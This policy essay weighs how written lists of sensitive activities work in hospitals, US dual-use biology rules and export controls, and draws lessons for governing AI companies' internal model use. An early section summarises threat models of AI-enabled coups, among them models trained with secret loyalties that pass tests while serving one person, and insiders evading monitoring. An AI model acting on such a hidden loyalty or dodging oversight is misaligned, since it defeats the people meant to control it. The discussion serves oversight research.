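# Lists of Sensitive Uses in Dual-Use Research, Intelligence Oversight and Export Controls, and What They Teach About Internal AI Use

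## What a sensitive-use list is and why AI developers may need one

A sensitive-use list is a written list of activities that may go ahead only after extra review or authorization. Hospitals keep such lists for dangerous drugs. Governments keep them for certain laboratory experiments, for investigations that touch politicians or journalists, and for exports that could end up in a weapons programme. The companies that build the most capable AI models may need one for internal use. A few people inside each company can use models that nobody outside has, and some uses could help them gain power illegitimately, by deceit, by force or by evading the people who have the right to stop them.

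Internal use means any use of a model inside the company that built it, including models the company has not yet released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Insiders may also have "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product.

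Outsiders see little of how developers use AI internally. A public release exposes a model to users and researchers, and companies often fix the problems they find. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal deployment provides no such feedback. When Stix and colleagues (2025) published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, they wrote that no governance of internal deployment existed. That has changed a little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two frontier AI laws with nearly identical text, require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a developer could probably comply without writing down which uses need approval. Delaney and colleagues sort the harms into sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse (such as a bioweapon or a large cyberattack) and theft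 of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. These categories don't clearly cover an executive asking an unreleased model how to force a regulator to do what the company wants.

### The threat from insiders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the extreme version of that case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. Anyone who seizes power today needs helpers, and helpers can refuse. They argue that AI that outperforms human experts would weaken that check in three ways. First, leaders could replace soldiers, officials or engineers with systems that obey only them, which they call singular loyalty. Second, someone who controls training could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it passes its tests and appears to serve the institution while working for someone else. A chief executive,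 for example, might have each generation of models build that loyalty into the next, until it reaches systems that an army buys. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, while everyone who might resist them has something weaker.

Exclusive access matters most for a company that wants to govern its own internal use, because it doesn't depend on AI being deployed elsewhere. Singular and secret loyalties become most dangerous once governments or armies have put AI into key posts, where a company's internal rules have little effect. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that AI companies will have exclusive access "by default", whereas a company that planted a secret loyalty would risk someone finding it years later with a better test. But when the host asked whether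 a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone, Davidson called it "a lot less clear", and thought the obvious move would be to ask the AI how to get loyal systems into critical positions. This seems to strengthen the case for a list. If exclusive access serves mainly as a route to singular or secret loyalties, then asking the AI for that advice is an internal use, and it comes early enough for somebody to stop it.

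All of this assumes AI far more capable than what existed when Davidson and his co-authors wrote. When asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10% but called the number "very made up". He thought company leaders were quite likely to want to increase their own power at the margin, and less likely to do something as flagrant as giving an AI a secret loyalty. A list is more relevant to the smaller acts, and it is useful against them even if a coup never becomes possible.

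The insiders a developer should worry about are also the best placed to escape its rules, because they know the gaps in its monitoring. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, singles out executives as the insiders who need the closest scrutiny. Forethought researchers expect that chief executives could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and that employees would find it hard to refuse them. Restricting access out of caution can make the problem worse. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to its own staff and a small set of customers and partners who used it for defence. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this sensible, and it was for cybersecurity, but it also left a powerful hacking tool in few hands.

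A model can sometimes refuse to help with misuse. Davidson and his co-authors want rules requiring such refusals, but they concede that a model may not recognize misuse within a single session. Legitimate work can look the same, since lobbying is legal and an engineer has to find a software flaw before patching it. Because some patterns emerge only over many sessions, Davidson and his co-authors also want companies to log use and review it against each user's role and duties. Someone then has to decide which uses need this review and who may approve them.

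### The parts of a list

Hospital drug lists show how such a list works in a setting where the harm is not in dispute. WVU Medicine's *High Alert Medications Require Independent Double Checks* (2019) names the drugs that a nurse may give only after a second person has checked them. Chemotherapy needs the check in every dosage form. A heparin flush (a dose of blood thinner that keeps a line clear) needs it only above 100 units per millilitre, and drugs that paralyse the muscles need it unless an anaesthesia provider handles the whole process. The list also has an entry for all "investigational drugs", which covers compounds that nobody could have named when the hospital wrote it. Anyone writing a list for unreleased AI models will want a similar entry. Some lists go further and end with a residual clause, which covers anything an official judges sensitive that no other entry names.

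The trigger is the fact or belief that obliges someone to seek review. On the ward it is a fact the nurse can read off the drug's label. She also decides whether the list covers the drug. This is called self-classification, because the person who wants to do the activity first decides whether it is on the list. It works tolerably well in a hospital, where the nurse can classify most drugs from the label and has nothing to gain from a wrong answer. An executive who wants help with a political strategy has no label to read and may have a good deal to gain from a wrong answer.

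The next step is approval. Adventist HealthCare's *2016 HRMC high-risk or high-alert medications* (2016) requires two nurses, or a nurse and a pharmacist, to verify the drug independently and document that they did so. Independence matters more than the second signature, because a colleague who works out the dose afresh may catch an error that one who only glances at the first nurse's sum would probably miss. Inside a company, a reviewer whose job depends on the person making the request is in much the same position as the colleague who only glances.

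A negative determination is a recorded finding that an activity is not on the list. These records are important where classification takes judgement, but not where the answer is obvious, as with ordinary saline on a hospital ward. Without negative determinations, an auditor can inspect the cases people submitted but not the ones they kept to themselves.

The two remaining parts are easy to leave out. Somebody has to check the record, and somebody has to be able to change the list. NursingCenter (2019) recommends that hospital managers monitor whether staff comply and how often the checks happen, and ask whether other drugs or steps need a check. It also recommends asking whether double checks are the best way to reduce errors, so entries can be removed from the list as well as added.

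### Missed cases and false alarms

A list can fail to catch a harmful activity (a missed case) or catch a harmless one (a false alarm). When the wording is crude, reducing one kind of error increases the other. If WVU Medicine lowered its heparin threshold from 100 units to 10, the second nurse would catch some errors that she now doesn't, but she would also check many flushes that were fine.

The trade-off between missed cases and false alarms gets much worse when the harm is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff at an AI company run 100,000 sessions a month on an unreleased model, and that ten of them are part of some attempt to gain power illegitimately. A narrow entry, "planning how to influence a named public official", flags 50 sessions, of which four are harmful. If the company widens the entry to "any work concerning government or politics", it flags 3,000 sessions, of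 which eight are harmful. Missed cases fall from six to two, but false alarms rise from 46 to 2,992. At half an hour per review, the monthly work rises from 25 hours to 1,500, or about nine full-time reviewers. Reviewers find a harmful session in about one of every 12 they check under the narrow entry, and in one of every 375 under the wide one.

On paper the company still catches four more cases, but in practice it may not, because tired reviewers start to approve things without checking them properly. An entry that is too wide can therefore cause missed cases of its own. Hospitals know this pattern. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), reports that people who rarely find a mistake while checking come to question whether the checks do any good, and that hospitals often use double checks as a quick fix for a medication system with deeper faults.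 ISMP still recommends the checks for selected drugs. ECRI (2021), a patient-safety organization affiliated with ISMP, adds that noncompliance seems to come down to the time a check takes.

Better wording sometimes reduces both errors at once, usually by adding a second fact. The heparin entry depends on the drug's concentration as well as its name. For AI use, the second fact might be the user's job. A question about a senator's voting record is less concerning from the government-affairs team than from someone whose duties never involve politics. Exceptions work in a similar way but are more dangerous. The hospital excuses anaesthesia providers because they are the experts. An AI company that excused its most senior people for the same reason would exempt the group that Davidson and his co-authors fear most.

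### Three precedents, and how to judge them

Three bodies of government rules have had to make these choices with more at stake than a hospital list.

The US life-sciences lists covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), which US policy from 2012 to 2026 defined as life-sciences research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The lists named biological agents and the experimental outcomes that made work on those agents worrying. The scientist who wanted to do an experiment was usually the first to judge whether the lists covered it.

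US rules on domestic intelligence collection give extra protection to people and groups whom investigators might be tempted to target for political reasons. At the FBI, a sensitive investigative matter (SIM) is one that involves the activities of officials, candidates, political or religious groups, news media or certain academics. It needs extra review. A sensitive query is a search of foreign-intelligence data using a term that identifies a protected kind of US person or group, such as an elected official or a media organization. Intelligence oversight is the closest of the three precedents to internal AI use because it restrains insiders with a powerful tool.

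Some export controls apply because of the end use, meaning what the buyer will do with the goods, or the end user, meaning who will have them. A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted goods because of their destination or intended use. Applying these rules therefore depends heavily on what the exporter knows about someone else's plans.

Four measures allow a comparison. Coverage is the share of harmful activities that the entries reach. Compliance is whether people submit what the list covers and carry out the review properly when they do. Burden includes the reviewers' hours, the delay, and the legitimate work that people drop to avoid asking. Ease of avoidance is how little someone has to change to escape review, for example by describing the project differently or splitting the task into smaller pieces. The hospital evidence is relevant to compliance and burden but hardly at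 all to avoidance, because the nurse is not trying to get the drug past her colleague.

Success on any of these is harder to show than failure, because a harm that a list prevented rarely leaves a trace. If a reviewer turns down an experiment, nobody learns whether it would have led to a dangerous virus, and a person who drops a plan because the list exists never appears in the record. Hospitals can record some prevented harms, such as a wrong dose caught by a second nurse, but even there the evidence is thin. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* describes two good-quality studies in which independent checks were associated with fewer medication errors, but very few studies that tested checks on selected high-alert drugs alone, which is the policy the institute recommends. Failures turn up in audits, court rulings and newspapers,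 so the published record of any list will look worse than the list deserves, by an amount that nobody can measure. Audits can count the cases that should have been reviewed but weren't, so compliance figures tend to be firmer than estimates of harm avoided.

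## How the life-sciences lists name agents and outcomes

The US rules on dual-use research grew out of two older lists, one of organisms and one of experiments. Congress created the first in 1996, after a researcher with ties to white supremacist groups tried to obtain plague bacteria from a culture collection. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the resulting Select Agent Program at first governed the transfer of 42 pathogens and toxins. It later also covered who may hold them and how laboratories must secure them.

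The second list came from a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, is usually called the Fink report. The committee wanted scientists to seek review before any experiment that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. give a pathogen resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
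4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change which species a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

None of the seven entries on the Fink list names an organism, which might be wise. In 2001, an Australian team trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that it had produced a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so a list of dangerous human pathogens would not have covered it. But the Fink list also covers a good deal of ordinary microbiology. A hospital laboratory that studies how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics could easily fall under the second entry.

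On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose tasks included writing criteria for identifying dual-use research. The board's 2007 report, *Proposed Framework for the Oversight of Dual Use Life Sciences Research*, defined DURC in terms that later policies adapted: research that, based on current understanding, could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, plants, animals, the environment or materiel (supplies and equipment). Almost any biology can eventually be misused, so the definition included the word "directly" to exclude most of it. According to the National Academies, the board wanted to emphasize that only a small set of experiments should raise serious issues.

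The board also listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special care, again without naming organisms. The last covered creating a new pathogen or reconstituting an extinct one.

### The 2012 test

No regular procedure existed for applying either list when two bird flu papers arrived in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made a modified H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for both studies.

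In December 2011 the NSABB unanimously recommended publishing the papers only with parts of the methods removed. Scientists objected loudly, and the government had no power to make anyone withhold the removed parts. In March 2012 the board voted in favor of publishing revised versions of both papers. The U.S. government released its *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* the same month.

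The policy joins the two older lists and adds the board's definition, so a project needs special handling only if three conditions all hold.

The first is that the project involves at least one of 15 agents and toxins, all of which the Select Agent Program already regulated. Eight are viruses that cause disease in people or animals: highly pathogenic avian influenza, reconstructed 1918 influenza, Ebola, Marburg, foot-and-mouth disease, rinderpest (a cattle plague), and variola major and variola minor, which cause smallpox. The other seven are the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders and melioidosis; botulinum toxin; and the bacterial strains that make it.

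The second condition is that the project produces, aims to produce, or can reasonably be expected to produce at least one of seven effects:

- it makes the agent more harmful;
- it disrupts immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness, without clinical or agricultural justification;
- it makes the agent resist useful treatments or evade detection;
- it makes the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
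- it changes which hosts or tissues the agent infects;
- it makes a host population more susceptible;
- it creates or reconstitutes an eradicated or extinct agent that is itself among the 15.

The third condition is a narrower version of the board's DURC definition. The threat must now be "significant", with "broad potential consequences", although the government also added national security to the things the research might threaten.

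The first condition is a fact about which agents a lab has, the second is a forecast of what an experiment will do, and the third is a judgement about what a stranger could do with the result. The policy exists so that reviewers make this last judgement, and the first two conditions can only exclude projects from it. This saves reviewers from having to make a hard judgement about every grant in biology, but it also excludes projects that would meet the third condition.

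Several details of wording prevent disputes. The effects include unintended but foreseeable results, so a harmless aim doesn't exempt a scientist's work. Weakened strains are exempt, but the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) defines them by reference to a published federal list, so a laboratory can't declare its own strain weakened. The immunity entry has an exception for clinical or agricultural justification, which allows vaccine research but leaves open who decides what is justified.

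A project that meets all three conditions may still go ahead. The funding agency works out a risk mitigation plan with the institution or researcher, which can change the experiment's design, add security or settle how to publish the results. If that isn't enough, the agency may request voluntary redactions, classify the work or withhold funding. When the policy came out, NIH had already searched its portfolio and found fewer than ten studies that warranted further risk management, according to CIDRAP News' *US debuts life sciences dual-use research policy*, which cites the Washington Post.

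The new test also displaced a more flexible power in the NSABB's charter, which had let the board give guidance on specific experiments that represented a new category of dual-use research. That power was close to a residual clause run by a committee. The April 2012 charter removed it, though the government could still choose to convene the board on complex cases.

### From the investigator to the risk plan

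The 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded. The U.S. government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014), in force from September 2015, set out a five-step process that gave most of the work to universities and other research institutions.

1. The principal investigator, who leads the project, notifies the institution's review body as soon as the work involves any of the 15 agents. The notice includes the investigator's own view on whether any of the seven effects applies.
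2. The review body has at least five members, and anyone who works on the project or has a direct financial interest in it must step aside. It confirms the agent and makes its own decision about the effects. If none applies, the review ends, though the investigator must keep watching for one.
3. If an effect does apply, the review body assesses the risks and decides whether the project is DURC. The institution reports the decision to the funding agency within 30 days, whichever way it went.
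4. For DURC, the institution drafts a risk mitigation plan with the investigator and the agency and submits it within 90 days. The agency must give a first response within 30 days and should settle the plan within 60.
5. The research should not proceed until the agency has approved the plan. After that the review body re-examines the plan at least once a year.

A project that used every allowance would wait about five months between the DURC finding and an approved plan.

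Self-classification has a limited role here. Any project that uses a listed agent goes to the review body, even if the investigator's opinion of its effects is wrong or self-serving. The government had asked the public who should judge the effects. Of 14 comments on the question, nine supported having investigators assess their own work, and four objected that the judgement was subjective or that investigators lacked the expertise. Under the final policy, both the investigator and the review body judge the effects. The only thing the investigator decides alone is whether the agent is on the list, which is a simple check.

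If the review body finds that an effect applies but the project isn't DURC, the funder is told. If it finds that no effect applies, the finding stays in the institution's files. The institution must normally keep those files for at least eight years, but outsiders don't see them unless they ask. A project on an unlisted agent leaves no record. An investigator can appeal a finding that a project is DURC, but the policy provides no appeal against a finding that it isn't.

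The government enforces the policy through research funding. An institution is covered if it receives federal funds for any life-sciences research and also works with one of the 15 agents. The National Institutes of Health's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight* (2014) states that the rules then apply to its work on those agents, even when a private donor pays for it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose funding for its other life-sciences research too. A company that takes no federal money need not follow the policy, although the government encourages it to.

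### From names to properties

Until 2014, officials had mostly feared that someone would misuse published results. A run of safety lapses at federal laboratories that year made them also fear that a dangerous new virus would escape by accident. That October, the government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

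To end the pause, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted it later that year as its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017).

The framework has no list of organisms. A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely to be highly virulent, highly transmissible and capable of uncontrollable spread among people. It counts as "enhanced" if it results from work that increased a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, so the work can start from almost any pathogen. Viruses found in nature are exempt however dangerous they are, and so are pathogens modified during surveillance or vaccine production.

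Under this framework, the funding agency classifies the project and refers the proposal to a department-level panel if it expects the work to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. The panel applies eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. It sees only the proposals the agency refers, and the agency has already judged the science good enough to consider funding. The Office of Science and Technology Policy recognized part of this problem and encouraged departments to put the reviewers in offices that don't report to the head of the component that wants to fund the work. But its guidance wasn't binding and applied only to federal funding. The NSABB had recommended covering all relevant research in the United States, whoever paid for it, and the White House left that for later.

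The U.S. government's *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the named list and the described one. Category 1 keeps the three-part structure of 2012 and widens each part:

- **Agents.** The 15 become all select agents, plus the most dangerous classes of pathogen in NIH's risk ranking, with some exceptions such as HIV and tuberculosis. An unranked human pathogen counts too if federal guidance recommends one of the two highest levels of laboratory containment.
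- **Outcomes.** The seven effects become nine outcomes, with toxins and the evasion of natural immunity spelled out.
- **Judgement.** The result need no longer be something that others could "directly" misapply. It is enough that someone could misuse it with no more than minor modification, and the consequences need not be "broad".

Category 2 describes properties, as the 2017 framework did, but sets a lower bar. A pandemic pathogen now has to be likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease, where the earlier text required it to be highly virulent. According to Texas Tech University's guidance, research falls into the category if it enhances a pathogen that already has pandemic potential, gives that potential to a pathogen that lacks it, or uses an extinct pandemic pathogen, even without enhancing it. Category 2 projects go to a department-level panel before the agency decides whether to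 fund them.

The drafters also defined "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that had been central since 2007. An outcome meets the definition if relevant experts would expect it to occur with a "non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be confident that it will, but an outcome that is technically possible and highly unlikely doesn't count.

The 2024 policy loosened one requirement. Under the 2014 policy, every project with a listed agent went to the review body. Now a project goes there when the investigator judges that it may fall into one of the categories, and that judgement covers the outcome as well as the agent. The list had become far longer, and sending every project with a listed agent to a committee would have been burdensome. But an investigator who sincerely expects no listed outcome can now decide alone that no review is needed, unless the funding agency chooses to look.

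The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. An executive order issued the day before required federal agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*. The replacement came in July 2026.

### Three cases

| Case | Listed agent (2012) | Listed effect (2012) | Direct misuse | Other rules that applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 in ferrets, 2011–12 | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Dutch export licensing |
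| Horsepox, 2018 | No | No | Arguable | The journal's own dual-use review |
| Boston University coronavirus, 2022 | No | Depends on the comparison | Doubtful | Local biosafety approval |

The H5N1 work is the easy case because the government wrote the policy with it in mind. Highly pathogenic avian influenza is on the list, and the experiments increased transmissibility and changed the host range. Only the third condition is open to argument. The NSABB unanimously opposed full publication, then voted in favour of revised papers within about four months.

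Even in this case, the agent condition is less clear than it looks. Fouchier started from an H5N1 virus, but Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid that combined one H5N1 gene with the remaining genes of the 2009 human pandemic strain. The 2012 policy has no rule for hybrids, so someone would have had to decide whether that was still avian influenza. The policy also could not have stopped publication of either paper by itself, because redaction was voluntary. Dutch export controls were stronger. The Netherlands treated Fouchier's manuscript as a controlled export, and he applied for a licence under protest.

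In January 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had recreated horsepox from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that scientists believe no longer exists in nature. The company that funded the work hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics worried less about horsepox itself than about the paper making it easier to recreate smallpox. Evans replied that the field already knew it could be done.

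The first condition excluded this project because the list of 15 agents includes both forms of variola but not horsepox. The project also fails the second condition, because the entry on extinct agents covers only those among the 15. The NSABB's 2007 wording had no such limit, so horsepox would have met it. Between 2007 and 2012, a drafting change narrowed the entry to fit the agent list, which excluded the horsepox case that arose six years later.

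Other US rules didn't help either. The funding conditions didn't apply because the laboratory was Canadian and the money private. The select agent rules don't name horsepox, and the 2017 framework covered only research that HHS was considering for funding. Evans had described the work to a World Health Organization committee on smallpox research in 2016, but the WHO's restrictions concern variola itself. *PLOS ONE*'s dual-use committee reviewed the manuscript and let it through. Even the 2024 policy would probably not have covered the work, because NIH ranks most poxviruses in a lower risk group and the policy's list of extinct pathogens contains only the two smallpox viruses and the 1918 influenza. People worried about what the horsepox work taught about variola, and a list entry based on the organism in the laboratory has trouble covering that risk.

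The third case came in October 2022, when researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a hybrid coronavirus that combined the Omicron variant's spike protein with the original 2020 strain. The hybrid killed 80% of the laboratory mice infected with it, a figure that made headlines. The original strain killed all the mice infected with it, and Omicron killed none.

The 2012 test ends at the first condition because no coronavirus is among the 15 agents. The second condition would have depended on which strain the hybrid was compared with, and the policy gives no rule for choosing one. The hybrid was far more harmful to mice than Omicron. It was somewhat less harmful than the original strain but better at escaping the antibodies that vaccines produce. The case for meeting the third condition looks weak, because most critics feared an accident and DURC is about misuse.

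The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the work. Since 2021 the select agent rules had covered hybrids of the COVID-19 virus with the 2003 SARS virus, but not hybrids of two COVID-19 variants. The 2017 framework came closest to covering the experiment. It could have applied if the researchers had proposed the work for HHS funding, but the university said that it had paid for the experiments itself and that federal grants had supported only tools and platforms. An official at the NIH institute that made the grants told the news site STAT that neither the applications nor the progress reports had mentioned this work. It is debatable whether the hybrid was an "enhanced" pathogen at all, and the framework's process for deciding that started with the funder, which didn't know about the experiment.

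The 2024 policy would have covered it more easily. The virus should be handled in high-containment laboratories, which satisfies the agent condition, and the list of outcomes includes disrupting existing immunity. The investigators would still have had to make the initial judgment about whether the policy applied.

### What a closed list of agents buys, and what it loses

The government said it kept the agent list at 15 because reviewing dual-use research would be new to many institutions and it wanted to start with a well-defined subset. Of the 18 comments on the 2013 draft that dealt with expanding the scope, 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one and seven favoured a wider one. Eight of the 18 warned that expansion would harm research. One commenter suggested dropping the agent list and reviewing any research that could produce one of the seven effects.

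That would have caught horsepox only if the drafters had also restored the 2007 wording on extinct agents. It would have brought the Boston case under review. It would also have covered a great deal of routine work on resistance and host range, and a committee would have had to forecast outcomes for each project. The added burden depends on how much an institution already reviews. One that was already reviewing all of its recombinant DNA and high-containment research told the government that a wider scope would add no burden.

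Outsiders can also check compliance with a closed list of agents more easily. All 15 agents were already select agents, so the authorities knew which laboratories held them, and their staff had passed FBI security assessments. An auditor can compare the register of laboratories with the projects that reached a review body. There is no similar register of researchers who expect their experiments to make a virus more transmissible.

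However, a list of names goes out of date. The government promised in 2014 to assess whether to add agents, but the list still had the same 15 after the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists also often replace a dangerous organism with a milder relative, which is good safety practice and should usually be encouraged. But the replacement puts the project outside the list's scope, even when the result applies equally well to the dangerous organism. Someone trying to avoid review could make the same substitution, and the paperwork would look identical.

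The official texts try to address this through voluntary measures. The 2014 policy notes that research outside the list may also be DURC and lets institutions review it, but without federal oversight of what they find. The 2024 policy likewise leaves computational work to voluntary guidance. An institution that follows this advice does extra work for no credit, and its competitors don't have to do it.

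A rule that describes properties can cover agents that no list names, but it again requires a forecast. Two competent virologists can disagree about whether a virus that nobody has made yet is "likely highly virulent". The agency considering the grant gave the first opinion under the 2017 rules, while the scientist applying for it did so under the 2024 rules.

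## How researchers applied the life-sciences lists, and what replaced them in 2026

Few projects fell under the lists. NIH searched its own grants in 2012 and found fewer than ten. According to the magazine Reason (2025), the panel that reviewed enhanced pathogens under the 2017 framework saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Other public figures are scarce, partly because institutions reported their findings to the agencies that funded them.

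These small numbers could mean that dangerous experiments are rare and the lists caught most of them. They could also mean that investigators didn't recognise their own work in the entries, or preferred not to. To find out, other experts would have to reassess a sample of projects that investigators had judged to be outside the lists. No agency seems to have published such a study. A missed case like the Boston University experiment, which the funder's paperwork never mentioned, wouldn't appear in any of these counts.

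The NSABB reviewed the rules again in 2023 and concluded that they covered too little. It thought the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen was too narrow because it required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and it wanted dual-use review to cover any human, animal or plant pathogen instead of 15 agents. The board was judging the wording of the rules and didn't estimate how often investigators had misclassified their work.

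### How biosafety staff read the rules

The people who would have had to apply the 2024 policy expected to disagree about what it covered. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants held 16 small-group discussions and two plenary ones, and Gillum, Knight and Vogel coded more than 200,000 words of transcript for recurring themes.

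Participants supported the policy's goals, but they found the text long, repetitive and unclear about key terms. One said that the staff responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". Another worried that two institutions would interpret the same rules in opposite ways. Participants also complained that nobody had funded the extra administration and that the agencies had not explained how inspections would work.

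The workshop is limited evidence. The organisers invited people through professional networks, the policy had not yet taken effect and never did, and a discussion can show what worries people but not how often they would misclassify research. Still, the participants were specialists whose job is to interpret such rules. If they couldn't say what the policy covered, an investigator filling in a form between experiments would probably do worse.

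Gillum and colleagues also cite Basbug and colleagues (2023), who found that high-status principal investigators often resist safety requirements, a problem that clearer definitions wouldn't fix.

### A machine's attempt at the same judgement

Nobody at the workshop classified real projects, but a preprint from May 2026 used a language model to assess real papers. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 biology preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for agent names, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361 papers. GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, nine of which concerned DURC. The researchers flagged a paper if its average across the three runs reached 3 on any criterion.

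The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, 114 of them on a DURC criterion. If the other 1,361 papers resembled these, the model would flag about 270 preprints on a DURC criterion, or one in 200 of the original collection. That is far more than the handful of projects that agencies identified, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the model applied broad criteria to published abstracts, while NIH had searched its own grants for work on 15 agents.

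A flag doesn't mean that anyone broke a rule either. Sharma and colleagues didn't check whether an institution had already reviewed the work, and they didn't have human experts check the results on a large scale. They read only titles and abstracts, which usually leave out the methods that would help someone misuse the research. One flagged preprint studied how bat coronaviruses spill over into people, which is ordinary public-health research.

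The disagreement between the scorers may be more useful than the number of flags. A second model, gpt-oss, gave the same papers an average score of 0.19 across all criteria, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16. GPT-4.1 also didn't fully agree with itself. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, none of its 17 criteria reached the 0.80 that researchers usually want for firm conclusions, and about half fell below the 0.67 they accept for exploratory work. Human experts may score more consistently, but committees read entries much like those the models read.

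The paper also labels some DURC criteria inconsistently. One appears as altered host range in a chart and as enhanced transmissibility in a table, so the paper's breakdown by type of effect isn't reliable.

### From the executive order to the new policy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025. It ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy and suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work until the replacement was ready.

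NIH therefore needed a definition immediately. The one it used, reproduced by the University of Maine's research-compliance office, covered any research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. NIH said it would end funding for such research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. It also told all grant holders to review their own ongoing work, which meant classifying it themselves using a one-sentence definition with no list of agents.

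More than fourteen months later, on 20 July 2026, the White House science office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which NIH announced on 28 July. The policy replaces the 2024 rules and the 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies before them.

Under the earlier rules, a listed project could usually go ahead once it had a plan to reduce its risks. The new policy bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research at all. "Potential DGOF" research may receive federal money only after an independent body has confirmed that it isn't the prohibited kind. The policy also bars federal money for life-sciences research involving "entities of concern", meaning certain countries, and certain institutions and individuals abroad.

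### Did only the list of agents disappear?

The policy's definition still centres on a list of seven outcomes, most of which date from 2012, although the drafters describe the policy as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

| Effect in the 2012 policy | Outcome in the 2026 policy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the agent more harmful | The same | Now explicitly includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules |
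| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness, without clinical or agricultural justification | Disrupts beneficial immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness | The exception for justified work is gone |
| Makes the agent resist useful treatments or evade detection | The same | None |
| Makes the agent more stable, transmissible or easier to disseminate | The same | None |
| Changes which hosts or tissues the agent infects | The same | None |
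| Makes a host population more susceptible | Makes a human, animal or plant population more susceptible | Spelled out |
| Recreates an eradicated or extinct agent that is among the 15 | Recreates any eradicated or extinct agent | The limit to listed agents is gone |

The 2026 replacement dropped the list of organisms but kept the list of experiments. Two of the edits to that list matter. The last entry now covers horsepox, which the 2012 wording left out. A clinical justification also no longer exempts vaccine research from the second entry. Instead, a footnote says that the benefits of developing medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the possible harm.

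The third condition changed more than the outcomes did. In 2012 it covered only misuse, but in 2026 it is met if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", whatever the route. It now includes laboratory accidents, which most critics of the Boston experiment had feared.

The policy also requires officials to draw up a new list of entities of concern, publish it "as appropriate" and review it at least once a year. The drafters evidently still found it useful to name countries and institutions.

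### What the vague terms have to do

Without an agent list, nearly any microbe can meet the first part of the definition. A biological agent is any microorganism, or infectious material or part of one, that can harm a human, animal, plant or other living organism, or spoil food, water or materials. Bread mould qualifies because it spoils food, and a virus that infects only bacteria seems to qualify because it harms living organisms.

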